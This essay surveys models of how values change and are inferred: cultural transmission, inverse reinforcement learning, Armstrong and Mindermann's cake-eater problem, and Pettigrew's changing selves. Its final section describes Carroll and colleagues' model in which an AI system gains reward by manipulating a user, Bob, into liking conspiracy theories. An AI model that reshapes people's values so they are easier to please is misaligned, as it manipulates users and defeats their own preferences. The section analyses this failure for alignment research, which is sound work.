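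Suppose a starts at 20%, with da = 0.6 and db = 0.4. In a town of 100 families, 20 parents hold a and 12 pass it on directly. The other 8 children copy someone at random, and on average 1.6 of them pick up a. Of the 80 children of b-parents, 48 copy someone at random, and on average 9.6 of them pick up a. The new total is 12 + 1.6 + 9.6 = 23.2, so q rises to 0.232. A modest advantage in teaching children eventually eliminates the other value if it stays constant. With these two probabilities, a becomes the majority in the eighth generation and passes 99% in the twenty-ninth, after some 700 or 800 years.

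Bisin and Verdier's main addition is to let parents choose how much effort to put into teaching their values. They assume that parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own values, an assumption they call imperfect empathy. Let V be how much worse an a-parent thinks her child's life would be with b than with a. Teaching makes a difference only if the child would otherwise have copied a b-holder, which has a probability of 1 − q, so an effort of d gives the parent an expected gain of d(1 − q)V. If that effort lowers her own welfare by d²/2, her best choice is d = (1 − q)V. Parents in a small minority therefore try hard, by spending more time with their children or choosing their school and neighbourhood with care, while parents in a large majority can rely mostly on society to pass on their values.

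If V is 1 for both groups, da = 1 − q and db = q. Starting again from 20%, da is 0.8 and db is 0.2, so the next value of q is 0.2 + 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.296. As a spreads, its holders put less effort into passing it on and holders of b put in more, until the two groups are equal in size and effort. Both values survive from any starting point except 0% and 100%. If the groups care to different degrees, a settles at a share of Va/(Va + Vb), which is 75% when Va = 0.9 and Vb = 0.3. The group that minds more about its children adopting the other value ends up larger, whether or not it has the better arguments.

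With more than two values, the same mechanism can eliminate the moderates. *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission* (Bisin and Verdier, 2023) describes a model by Wu and Zhang with three groups: left, centre and right. Suppose the left and right each have 40% of the population and the centre has 20%. Intolerance is 0.4 between neighbouring groups and 0.8 between left and right. Centrist parents put in an effort of 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, while parents on the left and right each put in 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.40. The centre therefore shrinks in every generation and eventually disappears. It would survive if the left and right were less than twice as intolerant of each other as they were of the centre.

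The model's predictions depend on how well parents can pass on their values. The twin studies suggest that much of the resemblance between parents and children is genetic, and the model doesn't separate genes from teaching. If the genetic resemblance were equally strong in both groups, it would add the same amount to da and db and cancel out of the difference between them. But if parents' own efforts have little effect, that difference will be small whatever they do, and the model will predict only slow change.

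### Following the majority and averaging opinions

Children may also prefer to copy what is common. The anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson studied this as "conformist transmission" in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985). A child who copies one adult at random will usually adopt the majority's value, but the probability of doing so equals the majority's share of the population, so on average the shares stay the same. A conformist child adopts the majority's value with a probability higher than that share.

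In a simple case, each child looks at three adults picked at random and adopts the value that at least two of them hold. The probability of ending up with a is 3q²(1 − q) + q³, which gives:

next q = q + q(1 − q)(2q − 1)

The last factor is negative when q is below one half and positive when q is above it, so the minority always shrinks. If a's share is 20%, it falls to 10.4% in one generation. The table compares this with the two versions of parental teaching.

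| Generation | Constant teaching (0.6 and 0.4) | Minorities teach harder | Children follow the majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 1 | 23.2% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 26.8% | 38.1% | 3.0% |
| 3 | 30.7% | 43.7% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 64.0% | 49.9% | 0.0% |

Conformity makes each community uniform, but it can keep communities different from one another. Suppose that one of two competing values is initially held by 60% of people in one isolated town and 40% in the next. Conformity will spread that value to everyone in the first town and eliminate it from the second. A later visitor might think the towns had always disagreed deeply, even though they began fairly close together.

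Many opinions are matters of degree, and for these the standard model is one that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Each person repeatedly replaces her opinion with a weighted average of her own and other people's:

next xᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

Here xⱼ is person j's current opinion and wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives it, and each person's weights add up to 1. Suppose Ben supports a policy at 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 and Carla supports it at 0.8. Ben gives his own opinion a weight of 0.7 and hers 0.3, while Carla gives hers 0.9 and his 0.1. After one round Ben is at 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.38 and Carla is at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. With further rounds, their opinions converge on 0.65, which is much closer to Carla's starting point because she gives Ben's opinion less weight than he gives hers. Larger groups also converge on one opinion if everyone influences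 everyone else at least indirectly and opinions don't cycle. As Bisin and Verdier note, models in which children average their parents' values with those of society also end with everyone holding the same values when the weights are fixed.

Since real societies seldom reach complete agreement, Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added an anchor in 1990. In their model each person gives some weight to the current average and the rest to the opinion she started with:

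next xᵢ = λᵢ(wᵢ₁x₁ + … + wᵢₙxₙ) + (1 − λᵢ)(xᵢ at the start)

If λ is 1 for everyone, this is DeGroot's model. If it is 0.5 for both Ben and Carla, they settle at about 0.33 and 0.76 without ever agreeing. The anchor works much like the settled dispositions in Kiley and Vaisey's surveys, to which people's answers tend to return. Neither model explains where the anchor came from.

### Testing the population models

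Alberto Bisin, Giorgio Topa and Thierry Verdier fitted a model of parental teaching to American data in *Religious Intermarriage and Socialization in the United States* (2004). They used the General Social Survey to estimate how strongly Protestants, Catholics and Jews wanted children of their own religion, given whom they married and how their children turned out. The results were consistent with all three groups having strong preferences and going to some trouble to act on them. The estimates also implied future population shares for each religion that differed sharply from those projected by extending current intermarriage rates. But the survey did not measure the strength of these preferences directly, so they inferred it from marriages and children's religion, the same behaviour the preferences were meant to explain. Religious affiliation is also easier to count than a value, and people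 who share a religion may differ widely in their other values.

In *Conformists and mavericks* (2008), Charles Efferson and colleagues tested for conformity in the laboratory. Participants chose repeatedly between two technologies, one of which paid better on average. Some learned what they had earned after each choice, while others saw only how many of the first group had picked each technology. Part of the second group was disproportionately likely to follow the majority, as the theory describes, and the rest ignored this information. A model in which everyone is equally conformist would therefore be wrong about this group. Outside the laboratory, a minority might survive because enough people ignore the majority.

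Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri tested averaging in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks* (2020), with 665 people in Indian villages and 350 Mexican students. Each participant received a clue about an unknown fact, guessed, saw a few neighbours' guesses and guessed again. The researchers estimated that about 90% of the villagers and half of the students followed the majority of recent guesses, as a version of DeGroot's model predicts. The others reasoned about what their neighbours must have known.

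Participants in both laboratory experiments earned money for finding the right answer, so it made sense for them to treat other people's choices as evidence. But someone who thinks abortion is wrong may learn that most of her neighbours disagree and see no reason to change her mind. These results are therefore better evidence of how beliefs spread than of how values do.

The models of parental teaching are also too slow to explain some of the best-documented changes. American support for same-sex marriage, for example, rose too fast for a process that depends on children replacing their parents. An averaging model could produce a rise that fast if supporters suddenly gained more influence than opponents, but the equations don't explain why that would happen.

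### Values nobody has yet thought of

In Bisin and Verdier's equation, if nobody holds a value, its q is 0 and stays 0. Conformist transmission has the same property. Averaging can produce opinions that nobody held before, but only between the existing extremes. If everyone's support for votes for women lies between 0.1 and 0.3, discussion in DeGroot's model will never bring anyone to 0.9. A few newer models escape this limit. Bisin and Verdier's review describes one in which parents push their children beyond their own position to make up for the influence of friends, so opinions can move apart indefinitely. Even in that model, opinions move along a scale that the modeller chose at the start.

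A modeller can easily add a small chance that a child takes up a value no adult holds, but must still specify the value. Models of individuals have the same limitation. Dietrich and List begin with a list of properties that could become salient, and a property missing from the list can never affect anyone's preferences. Hansson's model includes a step for adding a new option to a person's ranking, and Bradley has extended his approach to people who become aware of new possibilities. Both methods show how to fit a new idea in with existing preferences once somebody has had it.

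A forecaster in 1800 with perfect surveys and these equations might have made a fair attempt at predicting the spread of opposition to slavery, because many people already opposed it, but could not have included concern for genetic privacy, because nobody knew that genes existed. A society that adopted one of these models today as its official method for revising its values would also fix the list of things it could later come to value.

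## Whether values can be inferred from behaviour

Every model of changing preferences needs some values to start from, so modellers have to find out what people value. Surveys help, but people can misreport what they want or not know it. Economists and computer scientists have therefore tried to infer people's values from their behaviour.

### From choices to rewards

Revealed preference theory starts from single choices. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, describes a shopper who buys 3 apples and 4 oranges when 5 apples and 2 oranges would have cost the same. An economist would infer that she prefers the first bundle. With enough purchases at different prices, the economist can build a utility function that also ranks bundles she has never bought. But the method assumes that she buys what she ranks highest. If she picked up the wrong bag, the economist would record a preference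 she doesn't have.

Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, applies the same idea to sequences of actions. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which scores how good each action is in each situation, and searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. The inverse method infers the reward function from observed behaviour. A researcher picks a trial reward function, calculates how someone who maximised it would act, compares this with what the person did, and adjusts the function until the two match. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting route recommendations improved a measure of route quality by 16% to 24%.

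Since nobody chooses perfectly, most of these models assume that people pick better options more often, but not always. For a woman choosing between coffee and tea, the usual formula is:

P(coffee) = e^(βu(coffee)) / (e^(βu(coffee)) + e^(βu(tea)))

Here u is the utility of each drink and β measures how reliably she picks the better one. If she picks coffee 73% of the time, then β × (u(coffee) − u(tea)) is about 1. She might have a β of 1 and a utility difference of 1, or a β of 4 and a difference of only 0.25, which would mean a mild preference that she follows carefully. A β of −1 and a difference of −1 fit equally well, and would mean that she prefers tea but usually picks coffee. Researchers exclude this possibility by assuming that β is positive, which they can't infer from the 73%.

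Inference is difficult even if the person is known to be rational. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always fit someone's behaviour perfectly by assuming that the person finds each action rewarding in itself. If a man walks through a park to work every day, he may want to reach the office or simply to walk through the park. The two explanations predict different behaviour only if something changes, such as the office's location. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching a person in two sufficiently different environments can identify the reward function up to a constant, provided the person plans as the model assumes.

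### The cake eater

Without an assumption about how a person's values produce their behaviour, no amount of observation is enough to infer those values. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, separate a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. They prove that even if an observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, given a suitable planner. This is because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

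Take Iris, who eats a slice of cake every evening and says she wishes she didn't. At least three explanations predict what she does:

| Planner | Reward for eating cake | Reward for leaving it | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the act with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Picks the act with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Eats cake |
| Eats cake out of habit, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Eats cake |

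A friend who wanted to give Iris what she wants would buy her more cake on the first explanation and hide it on the second. On the third, neither action would make a difference to her.

Iris's stated regret does not settle the matter, because talking is behaviour too and each explanation can account for it. Perhaps she enjoys sounding disciplined, always says what she least wants to say, or complains out of habit. Her words are evidence about whether she wants cake only if we assume that people usually mean what they say.

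When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so none can be much simpler than the behaviour. The three explanations in the table come close to this minimum, since each needs only a description of what Iris does and a few extra instructions.

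Iris's friends would say that she enjoys cake but cares more about her health, and gives in when she is tired. This explanation is longer because a program would have to specify how much she enjoys cake, how much she cares about her health and how far tiredness distorts her choices. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't use simplicity even to distinguish what Iris wants from the exact opposite.

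The result about the simple explanations holds for any reasonable programming language, though in a contrived language any explanation could be the shortest. The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it by noting that known biases take a lot of detail to describe, and that researchers have long failed to find a simple recipe for separating people's aims from their mistakes. They also argue that counting a program's running time as well as its length would not solve the problem.

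### What people assume about one another

Iris's friends still seem to understand her. People often agree about one another's motives, although the theorem applies to them as much as to computers. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. The friends assume, for example, that sweet food is pleasant and that hardly anyone does something every night if she hates it.

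This explains how everyday understanding is possible, but it also means that the values people infer depend partly on their prior assumptions, which vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and a 1974 study in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. An acquaintance who thinks that expressing regret about cake is just good manners will conclude that Iris wants the cake and is being polite. Everything she does could fit either view. People are probably alike enough for their shared assumptions to work better than guessing, but those assumptions should be least reliable about people whose lives are very different, including those of other centuries.

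Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a program could learn a person's biases from data along with her aims. They used simulated agents that moved around a grid in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some agents planned perfectly, while others were short-sighted or overconfident. One version of the program started from the assumption that the agents were close to rational, and another did not. To score each version, the researchers calculated how much of the available reward someone would earn by acting on the rewards it had inferred. For agents that planned perfectly, the results were:

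| Version | Correct predictions of the agent's moves | Share of available reward earned |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from near-rationality | 64% | 88% |
| No such start | 72% | 3% |

The version that predicted behaviour better inferred almost nothing about the agents' true rewards. A third version, which was given the true rewards for some tasks, inferred the rest about as well as the first did. Both successful versions therefore needed information that the behaviour did not supply. With real people, nobody knows the true rewards, so researchers cannot check their inferences against them.

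Researchers disagree about how accurate the assumptions have to be. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that small, specially constructed biases can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. But under conditions they consider reasonable, the error grows only in proportion to the error in the model of the person. Skalse and Abate (2024) conclude more pessimistically in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the rewards. Their *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much ambiguity remains under each of the most common models of behaviour. Better psychology would help if real people meet Hong and colleagues' conditions, but whether they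 do is also a question about how people turn aims into actions.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that assuming people make sensible use of limited time and attention might avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem. This assumption counts against the second explanation of Iris's behaviour, because finding the worst option every evening takes as much thought as finding the best and gains her nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea and thought it extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that it treats people's goals as roughly the same as evolution's. In any case, the 2024 proposal is another normative assumption, though a plausible one.

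A person's bias can even make her values easier to infer, if the observer knows what the bias is. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two prizes lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever prize is larger, so an observer can't tell from her path which she values more. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger prize, which lets the observer infer her preference.

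An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet in a poker game against Bob. She may want his money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter him by losing and think his confidence means he has the better hand. She calls in either case, but a record of her reasoning would show whether she was studying the cards or Bob. If Alice is human, that record would be in her brain, and the observer would first have to work out which brain activity represents the cards.

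### Kidney choices that changed

Even with the right assumptions, values will be difficult to infer if people keep changing their answers. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The study described each patient by eight features, including the years of life a transplant would add, the number of dependent children, past drinking, violent crimes and time on the waiting list.

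The researchers planned five sessions, with up to three days between them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid responses in at least three sessions, and the analysis covers only those participants. Each session contained 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered each time so that participants would not remember the pairs.

On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Someone who answered six times by tossing a coin would differ from their most common answer about 34% of the time. Participants were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the advantages were split evenly between the two patients.

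Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model of each participant's decisions for each session. Models from sessions further apart tended to agree less, although the correlation was weak (−0.12). The researchers then divided participants by whether their answers and their fitted models were more or less stable than the median. Of the participants, 147 were stable on both measures, 153 were unstable on both and 104 were stable on only one.

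These differences affected how well AI models could predict people's choices. When the researchers trained a model on each participant's own answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. With a language model trained on everyone's answers, the gap was 5 points, but that model made more errors for every group. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse as time passed after training. Some of this error is unavoidable, because no model given only the two patients can correctly predict both answers when someone answers the same question differently.

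Keswani and colleagues ask which of a person's answers an AI system should follow when they conflict. Participants whose answers were stable came to rely on fewer features over time. Their earlier answers are the better guide to their values if they were tired and taking shortcuts, but their later ones are better if practice had helped them work out what mattered. Many of the others kept using many features, either because they had not yet formed a view or because they were considering each case carefully. The choices alone cannot show which explanation is correct, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also arises with real people. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers also need to collect people's reasons. They asked participants for theirs only at the end of the fifth session, which 132 people completed.

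The study covered two weeks of hypothetical choices by members of the public, so the results may not apply to doctors or to changes over years. More than two-thirds of the people who began are missing from the analysis, and those who stayed may have been more careful than the rest.

### Choices with no ranking behind them

Some participants may have wavered because neither patient seemed the better choice and the survey made them choose. Wang discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who must either join the Free French to fight the Nazis or stay with his elderly mother. The student finds neither option better. If the options were equal, any small improvement to one, such as a slightly more useful post in the army, should decide the matter. It does not, so they are not equal either. The student's preferences are therefore incomplete. No utility function can represent them, because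 it would assign each option a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

In *Aligning AI with Human Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang (2025) argues that besides being better, worse or equal, options can be related by what she calls parity. Options on a par are very different in kind but roughly similar in overall value. For example, someone can taste two teas, find neither better and still have no preference when one of them improves slightly. Chang rejects the explanation that the taster lacks information, since the taster is the authority on what tastes better to her. A critic could answer that people are sometimes unsure even of their own tastes, as the experiments with switched jams suggest. Chang also denies that the problem is vague language, because people may settle a vague question by choosing a more precise definition, but nobody should use that method to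 decide whether to place a child in foster care.

On Chang's view, a person can resolve such a choice by committing to one option, which gives it a value for her that it did not have before. In that case, an observer who treats the choice as evidence of an earlier ranking will be wrong, however rational the chooser is. Wang gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. This person may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or formed the preference while deciding, and an observer could not tell which from the booking alone.

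*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that surveys usually don't let people answer that two options are incomparable, which can make a fully rational person look irrational. Wang doubts that adding an "incomparable" button would be enough, because most people would struggle to tell incomparability from indifference or uncertainty. *The Specification Trap* (2025) stresses that being unsure which utility function someone has is different from being unsure whether she has one.

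Incomplete preferences can still be modelled mathematically. Wang draws on a theory by Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz in which two options are incomparable if it is permissible to prefer either one. Suppose a traveller scores Lisbon 8 for low cost and 5 for architecture, and Barcelona 5 and 8. She thinks any weight on cost from 0.4 to 0.6 is reasonable, with the rest on architecture. Barcelona scores higher at 0.4, by 6.8 to 6.2, and Lisbon scores higher at 0.6 by the same margin, so she has no overall preference. If Lisbon's cost score rises to 8.5, she still has none, because Barcelona still scores higher at 0.4, by 6.8 to 6.4. If it rises to 10, Lisbon is better at every permitted weight. A model with several utility functions, one for each permitted weight, can therefore represent both the cases where she has a clear preference and those where she doesn't.

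Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that a complete list of preferences would leave out people's reasons. Someone who values honesty has to judge what counts as honest, and a ranking of past options doesn't show how she would judge a new case. The standard reward function scores each action by the present situation alone, so it can't easily express the value of keeping a promise, which depends on what someone said earlier. A utility function over whole histories can express this, but it can also fit any behaviour, which brings back the problem of the man in the park. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would instead build separate models of how people apply each value, how they weigh the results where they can, and how they then decide.

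Preference models also have a strong practical defence. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the assumption that people act to satisfy their preferences "wildly successful" in economics and other fields, and accept that any replacement must be similarly compact to be useful. Wang expects such models to remain important because data on behaviour are plentiful and the alternatives rely more on experts, which makes them less democratic. The models can also predict the effects of policies that nobody has tried. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, so past data provide little evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe a model estimated from Danes' car ownership and trading. It predicts that cutting this tax and raising the petrol tax would make most citizens better off, increase revenue and reduce emissions.

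These methods suit choices of car and route unusually well, because people make such choices often and are used to weighing money against time and comfort. Researchers can also check a route model against the next day's trips. They have no such test for a model of who people think should receive a kidney, because even perfect predictions of people's answers would not show which answers reflect their values.

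## Whose values should count when values change

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) imagines a young nobleman in nineteenth-century Russia who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that ideals can fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He also makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to consent. A person who has received a promise can normally release the one who made it, but Parfit argues that the wife may reasonably think her husband cannot release her.

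She knows what he valued as a young man and what he values now, so even a perfect method of inferring values from behaviour wouldn't tell her which values to follow.

Parfit argues that she made the promise to someone who, in a sense, no longer exists. Memories, intentions, character and ideals connect a person to his past. When these connections become weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self, and the later self can't cancel a promise made to the earlier one. Parfit compares her promise to one made to a dead man to help his children. He contrasts it with the case of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can refuse because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly and wants something else.

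The idea of successive selves also counts against the young socialist. If the middle-aged landowner is someone else, the young socialist has given away another person's inheritance. Parfit notes that someone who promises "I, and all my later selves, will help you" may be able to bind only his present self.

### Present values or later ones

In standard decision theory, people choose by the values they hold at the time. On that view, the young Russian is right to sign. It would be odd for him to care about the peasants but not help them because he will one day stop caring.

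Someone who follows their present values can still take their later tastes into account. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines someone who enjoys lemon sorbet more on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream more on Fridays. If a friend asks him on Monday which to deliver on Friday, he should say chocolate, because his fundamental preference, for enjoyment, is the same all week. Present and later values conflict only when a fundamental preference changes.

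If a person's values change, a rule of following present values gives conflicting advice at different times. Under this rule, a young man whose values favor signing a binding document should sign it, then try to break it when he is older and his values oppose it. If he pays one lawyer to draw it up and another to get him out of it, he has spent money to end where he began. Which values prevail then depends on which he acted on first and how hard the document is to undo. The rule also gives people no reason to allow for a later change in their values, even when they make a vow at eighteen.

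An alternative is to follow the values a person will hold when the results of a decision arrive, because he will have to live with them then. Pettigrew's Erik can pay £50 now for a trip to a theme park when he is ninety. He would love the rides today but probably won't at ninety, so he should keep his money. But the same rule implies that the Russian should keep his land.

Judging choices by later values also makes it too easy to justify abandoning what one cares about. Suppose a woman under an oppressive government rates her life at 2. She could campaign for reform and raise it to 4, or train herself to admire the government and reach 10. If the choice is judged by the values she would end up with, she should learn to admire the government. Pettigrew finds such advice monstrous in an oppressive society. Even in milder cases, he thinks we would doubt that someone who gave up her values so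 readily had ever really held them.

Governments face a version of this problem when they steer people's choices. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a government may do this if the people themselves would judge that it left them better off. L. A. Paul and Sunstein later saw a difficulty with this test, as Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*. A policy that changes people's values can pass the test simply because the change made them approve of it.

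Sometimes no choice would satisfy the later self. Cheragh, another of Pettigrew's characters, has been planning a novel for five years. Writing it would raise her literary standards so high that the novel would fall short of them, and she would wish she hadn't bothered. If she didn't write it, her standards would stay where they are and she would wish she had written it.

### Adding the selves together

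Pettigrew's own solution treats a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. Each self has a utility for each outcome, and the person choosing now takes a weighted sum:

U(outcome) = w(past) × U(past) + w(present) × U(present) + w(later) × U(later)

The weights add up to 1. If she isn't sure what will happen, she averages the results using her current probabilities. Her later beliefs don't need a separate weight, because her current beliefs should already reflect whatever she expects to learn. This isn't true of values. A woman's certainty that she will love police work in ten years doesn't by itself give her a reason to love it now.

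Pettigrew's main example is Aneri, who has job offers as a police officer and as a conservation officer. She values following rules slightly more than directing her own work, and conservation would suit her fairly well. Police work would frustrate her at first, but research on trainees suggests that the job makes people value conformity more, so she would probably come to like it.

| | Life as a police officer | Life as a conservation officer |
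|---|---|---|
| Past Aneri's utility | 2 | 6 |
| Present Aneri's utility | 2 | 6 |
| Later Aneri's utility | 18 | 6 |

Let w be the weight of her later self, so that her past and present selves share the remaining 1 − w. Conservation scores 6 whatever the weights are. Police work scores 2(1 − w) + 18w, or 2 + 16w, which is more than 6 when w is above 1/4. If w is 0.2, police work scores 5.2 and she should turn it down, but if w is 0.3, it scores 6.8 and she should accept. Both simpler rules are special cases of this sum. Counting only present values (w = 0) leads to conservation, and counting only later values (w = 1) leads to police work.

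The answer also depends on measuring all of Aneri's selves on one scale. The units of utility are arbitrary, so Aneri may rate her life 18 as an officer only because she uses bigger numbers than she did as an applicant. If that 18 equals 9 on the applicant's scale, police work scores 2 + 7w, and w has to exceed 4/7, or about 57%. Pettigrew thinks people can make such comparisons, but choosing a scale can matter as much as choosing the weights.

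It is unusual to count the values of past selves when making a decision. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange to decide partly by what one wanted ten years ago, and few people feel bound by a childhood wish to drive trains. Pettigrew replies with the example of Blandine, who gave up time with friends for years to practise her instruments, because she wanted to make music, and to study hard, because she needed another way to earn a living. Two weeks ago she lost interest in music and became fascinated by particle physics. She now has a university place because of her earlier self's work. Pettigrew argues that if a student can reasonably give some weight to the hopes of a dead grandmother who made sacrifices for her education, Blandine may give some weight to the hopes of her earlier self.

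He finds almost no rule of rationality that fixes the weights. With equal weights, adapting would still be the better choice for the woman under the oppressive government, since it averages (2 + 2 + 10)/3, or about 4.7, and reform gives her only 4. He suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of one's memories and whose values are closer to one's present ones. Reducing the weight as values move further from the present ones stops a later self from deciding the choice simply because its utilities are extreme. With a fixed weight, just over 4% would be enough for Aneri to choose the police if her later self's utility were 100.

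Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that closeness can give the wrong answer. Fernando can commit himself now to giving 10% of his pension to charity. He wants to, but he knows that on retiring he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew's weights favour his generous present self. Fernanda wants the portraits now and will want to give to charity later, so the same weights favour committing herself to the portraits. Burri thinks it reasonable to give Fernanda's later self more weight because her later values are morally better. Pettigrew's formula allows this, but it also allows the opposite. Anyone who sets the weights by moral merit has already decided which values are better, so the formula does not help them make that decision.

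I think the objection is right, though the formula is still useful. Aneri can learn from it that her choice depends on whether her later self deserves more than a quarter of the say, which is easier to think about than which life is better. But weighting by closeness biases every decision towards present values, and present values made the first rule too rigid.

### When someone else can change a person's values

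Aneri chooses for herself, but a doctor, a government or a computer program that acts on someone's behalf may also change what that person wants, and may do so because the changed person is easier to please. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this problem mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*.

The usual model of sequential decisions has a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how actions lead from one situation to the next, and a single reward function. Carroll and colleagues add a set of mental states that the person could be in, each with its own reward function, and let actions change the mental state as well as the situation. They call the result a dynamic reward Markov decision process. If θ₀ is the person's mental state at the start, θ₁ the state one step later and so on, there are at least two ways to score a series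 of actions a₀, a₁, a₂:

values held at each step: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₁, a₁) + R(θ₂, a₂)

initial values throughout: R(θ₀, a₀) + R(θ₀, a₁) + R(θ₀, a₂)

In their main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob doesn't want to see them and rates the first at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further one at +100. If the system later leaves him alone, he goes back to his original state. The table shows how ten steps of conspiracy theories score.

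| Values used for scoring | First step | Each later step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those Bob holds at each step | −100 | +100 | +800 |
| Those he started with | −100 | −100 | −1,000 |
| Those he ends with | +100 | +100 | +1,000 |

A system that scores each step by the values Bob holds at that step should convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead, because the later rewards outweigh the 100 he loses at the start. Carroll and colleagues also prove a more general result for people with two possible mental states, where the change from the first to the second is permanent and its effects are certain. If the second state allows a higher average reward in the long run, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change.

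Scoring by Bob's initial values protects him here, but only because he started out disliking conspiracy theories. If he had started as a believer, the system would keep him one, and if he stopped believing, it would convert him again. Asking him from time to time what he wants would not help, because while he was a believer he would ask for more conspiracy theories.

Serving people's initial values can even lead them to reject those values. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would come to hate it. A system that served his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and to remain one, although his later self would rate every step at −10.

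Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, including these, and find a serious fault in each.

| Objective | How it scores the system's actions | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the values held at each step | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | By the values held at the end | Ignores earlier objections, so manipulating Bob pays even in a single step |
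| Initial reward | By the values held at the start | Entrenches them, or makes people like Derek miserable for their sake |
| Natural shifts | By the values the person would have held at each step without the system | Gives up on helping people improve further, and can still make Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current values, but the system may not alter how values develop | Often leaves little to do except nothing |
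| Myopic reward | By current values, one step at a time | Still favours clickbait, which pleases now and annoys later, and rules out useful plans |
| Privileged reward | By one set of values chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and acting on it can still lead the person away from it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Allows only plans that every set of values the person could come to hold rates at least as good as doing nothing, and picks one that can't be improved for one set without loss to another | Often only doing nothing passes |

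The last objective is the most attractive, because no possible version of a person has reason to wish the system had never existed. A language course might meet it if both the keen and the bored versions of a student would prefer taking the course to not taking it. Bob's case fails because his original self objects to the conspiracy theories. The system must therefore leave him alone permanently, even if he has already become a believer and hates being left alone.

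Carroll and colleagues then give another example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she is energetic she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would approve of nudging Diana but disapprove of converting Bob. A rule that uses only the numbers has to judge both cases the same way. This includes Pettigrew's sum, unless its weights reflect something besides the numbers, such as whether the change was legitimate.

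The model is deliberately simple, and it assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each arises. This makes the conclusion stronger, since the difficulty remains even with this knowledge. "Doing nothing" is harder to define for a system people already use every day. Reward functions in this model also include moods and beliefs, so Bob may have changed mostly in his beliefs and Diana mostly in her energy, without either changing a fundamental preference.

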